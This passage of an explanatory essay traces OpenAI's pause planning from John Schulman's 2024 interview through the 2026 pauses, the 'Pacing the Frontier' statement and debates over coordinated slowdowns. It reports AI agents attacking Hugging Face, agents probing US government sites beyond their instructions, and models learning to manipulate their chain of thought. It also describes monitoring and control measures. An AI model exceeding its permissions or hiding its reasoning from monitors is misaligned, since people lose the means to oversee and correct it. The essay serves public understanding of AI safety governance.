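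Commenters in the LessWrong thread about the resignations were also alarmed. One called the interview "terrifying" and said that Schulman had not thought about AGI in much depth. Another thought he seemed nervous and a little unprepared, and noticed that most of his interesting ideas were about making models more capable. Mowshowitz replied that the interview had gone about as well as it could have. He wrote that he didn't want to see false confidence and that OpenAI's lack of a plan "is not news".

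Some of the alarm was based on a stronger forecast than Schulman had made. Labenz said on the podcast that Schulman expected AGI in two to three years, and the commenter who found the interview terrifying wrote that Schulman expected it in one to five years. Schulman had only said that it "could be" two or three.

A user in *OpenAI Cofounder John Schulman Interview*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, had the opposite doubt and was skeptical that there was much to prepare for. The user expected GPT-4o to spread AI more widely but saw little sign that models were becoming more capable, and even some decline. That doubt was reasonable in May 2024, when no model had clearly surpassed GPT-4 more than a year after its release, but progress since then has settled the question in Schulman's favor.

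### What one interview can show about a company

Schulman's answers about a pause were vague, but he could be precise about questions OpenAI had already worked out. When Patel asked whose wishes an aligned AI should follow, Schulman turned to the Model Spec. He listed the parties whose interests might conflict: users, developers who build on OpenAI's models, OpenAI and the rest of humanity. He gave the rule of thumb that a model should mostly follow instructions unless this harms other people, and explained why the document worked through difficult examples.

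The contrast suggests that Schulman had no comparable plan for early AGI in mind, but it can't prove that nobody at OpenAI had one. He also didn't mention the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who judged OpenAI by the interview alone would have wrongly concluded that it had no written thresholds.

Stopping or changing a model's training would have directly affected the team Schulman ran, so if OpenAI had a detailed plan for doing so in an emergency, he was one of the people who most needed to know it. His answers are therefore fairly good evidence that the company had no plan its senior researchers were ready to carry out, even if someone elsewhere had drafted one.

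The interview adds little support for the wider charge that OpenAI was neglecting safety, beyond what Leike had said from inside the company. Mowshowitz agreed, writing that how alarming people found the interview would depend on what they already knew. He said its worst news was already public, including OpenAI's short timelines, its unready safety work and the difficulty of coordinating with rivals.

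## What has become of OpenAI's plans and of the idea of a coordinated pause?

Schulman ran OpenAI's alignment work for less than three months. On 5 August 2024 he announced on X that he was joining Anthropic, where Leike already worked. He wrote that he wanted to focus more deeply on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving for lack of support, because OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. Even if he had enough support, OpenAI had lost the person Mowshowitz thought best suited to the job. Schulman left Anthropic too in February 2025 and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

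Schulman had not said in the interview what level of danger would trigger a pause or what result would end one, so OpenAI had to work out both without him.

### What OpenAI put in writing in 2024 and 2025

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024, and the company split up his AGI Readiness team. In his farewell post he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced models), nor the world was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. His judgment carries more weight than Schulman's hesitations, because readiness was his job and he wasn't improvising. But he was judging OpenAI's preparations and didn't specify what the company should do in an emergency.

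In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety and alignment. Like Schulman, the company saw gradual progress as an advantage. It also acknowledged that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, in which case it would probably test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release things the AI had invented while withholding the AI itself. These measures are fairly specific, but they all restrict the use of a finished model, and none would stop OpenAI from training the next one. OpenAI described the trigger for them only in general terms, as unacceptable risk, and gave no test for lifting the restrictions.

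Mowshowitz thought the document was mostly very good but disagreed with its assumption that AI can remain a "mere tool" under human direction. He expected people to give AI systems goals of their own and to stop involving humans once they contributed nothing. He thought competition would push people to do this even if alignment were solved. Patel had made a similar point to Schulman about AI-run firms. Mowshowitz also argued that releasing models step by step is a good strategy only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

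OpenAI's own research department offers some evidence on this dispute. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", but agents were doing a growing share of the work those decisions depend on. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Mowshowitz's prediction was about what happens once human involvement no longer helps, and OpenAI had not reached that point.

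In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which now had two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI would not release a model that reached High until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reached Critical also needed sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group would recommend safeguards, the company's leaders could approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee would oversee them. The framework therefore set a trigger and an action for each threshold. It also outlined an exit condition, since work could continue once the safeguards were sufficient, but the people who decided what was sufficient ran a company that stood to gain from continuing.

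OpenAI also added a clause saying that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. The clause lets OpenAI relax a restriction because a competitor has been careless, even though its own model has become no safer. The argument for it is that one company's restraint protects people less if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. Schulman had foreseen this kind of compromise, and OpenAI had now written the conditions for it into its policy, whereas the Charter had treated a rival's progress as a reason to stop competing.

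### The pauses of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Two months later, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company began to halt activities.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its test environments, tried to break into them and extended its monitoring. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI was training smaller models to collect more evidence of alignment before going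 ahead.

These were more or less the actions Schulman had listed in 2024, but they were triggered by a real break-in that OpenAI had not foreseen in its thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". A job on the research computers could resume when it met listed requirements for isolation and monitoring, which engineers can check. For resuming the largest run, OpenAI asked for more evidence of alignment but did not say how much.

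OpenAI's new monitoring rule was more exact. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. That is a lot for a company under competitive pressure, and close to the share of computing power it had once pledged to the Superalignment team.

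Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical capability threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI did not wait for proof, which suggests it took the threshold seriously.

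The action was milder than some readers of the framework expected. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described Critical as the level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, raised a similar issue about the July incident, saying that OpenAI's controlling nonprofit must answer for decisions such as how quickly to resume training after a partial fix.

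### Pachocki's warning and what followed

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay on why he was worried. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

His argument starts from generalization, how a model behaves in situations unlike those it trained on. Developers can reward good behavior, but they can't be sure it will carry over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of when values carry over, developers have to watch what models do. OpenAI's main approach has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this less and less. Models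 now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out any reasoning.

This makes it harder to specify when a pause should end. If the monitoring Schulman counted on is becoming less informative as models improve, a company that pauses until it has reassuring evidence may find that evidence harder to get with each new model.

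Pachocki proposed that confidence in safety should limit how fast developers scale up, and that slowdowns should become common until there are shared "safety bars", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He did not say where the first bar should be. As a reason to keep going, he said the world will need strong, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. The call for auditors conflicts with OpenAI's lobbying. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states.

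OpenAI paused again later that month. On 25 September it disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause was far more concrete than anything Schulman had described, but ending it still depended on the company feeling confident, much like his "pretty sure".

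Three days later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI therefore held the model back because of how it behaved, whereas the formal thresholds measured capabilities. OpenAI did not release that version in October as planned, and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

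On 18 November OpenAI gathered its practices into *Managing frontier AI risk*, with separate measures for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures have clear triggers and actions, but they stop only a single job, which a company can restart in an afternoon. Being able to stop a job quickly doesn't make it easier to decide whether to train a much more capable model at all.

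### "Pacing the Frontier"

All of these measures applied only to OpenAI. Schulman had said in 2024 that the developers would need to agree on limits together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, he signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It eventually had 1,386 signatures from employees of AI companies, including Pachocki, Leike and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research.

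The signatories were asking for the means to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. They reason that AI may soon do much of the work of building its successors, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, but each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone.

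Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing whatever the other does, so they end up with an outcome neither wanted. Promises don't solve this, because a company can secretly break them. If each company could check what the other was doing and had some way to respond to cheating, it could agree to slow down for as long as the other did. When Schulman spoke to Patel, he left open how companies in a joint pause would check on each other and respond to cheating.

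Schulman wrote that he had signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". When a view is common knowledge, people share it, know that the others share it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who would support a slowdown if others did must first learn that they would. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

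Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote another comment that is easy to attribute to Schulman by mistake, because it appears just below Schulman's name on the statement's page. Zhao begins with "AI is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for" and adds that AI may soon exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. A plain-text copy of the page by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, confirms who wrote each comment. Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, almost two years after he had left OpenAI.

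In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz endorsed the letter's full text and called it the most important open letter in years. He liked that people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether the time to act had come, though he would have been more explicit about the risk to human survival. He wrote that before the Hugging Face attack he would have opposed forcing a general slowdown, but would have required any lab that failed safety tests to stop frontier training until it could pass. Such a pause would have a defined end, provided somebody can design a test that a dangerous model can't pass. After the attack, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe misalignment problems.

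He also reprinted a much harsher reading by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time but doubted the signatories' plans for using it. He argued that security measures would not hold a self-improving superintelligence, and that oversight might sound nice without solving the problem. Mowshowitz thought parts of this were too harsh, and that the vagueness was necessary to get so many signatures. But Soares was raising the question Schulman couldn't answer in 2024, which was what everyone would be waiting for.

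The support was also uneven. Figures that Mowshowitz reprinted put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, although senior researchers were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. He found Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so it was hardly a staff revolt. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival labs at a company meeting.

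The government they had appealed to was reluctant. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the US couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

### How much one company can do

On 30 November OpenAI proposed a way for the companies to hold back together. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further, and the first check would test how well people can monitor a model. The proposal has the right parts, a trigger and an exit condition that would apply to everyone. But the company left open where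 the first threshold lies and what evidence would pass the check, as ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, points out. The first check also depends on monitoring, which Pachocki had just described as getting harder.

The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

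Anthropic's six-week delay may have gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because Anthropic held up only one stage of one model while its smaller-scale research continued, and nothing obliged its competitors to wait. A delay can still be worthwhile if it makes the next model safer or shows rivals that holding back is possible, and the estimate doesn't include either benefit. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic had moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

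Amodei's remedy is legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's principles, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Those evaluators could check compliance, at least within the US. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

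Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the US could without losing. This condition for ending a pause is explicit, but it depends on diplomacy failing rather than on anyone having learned to make the systems safe.
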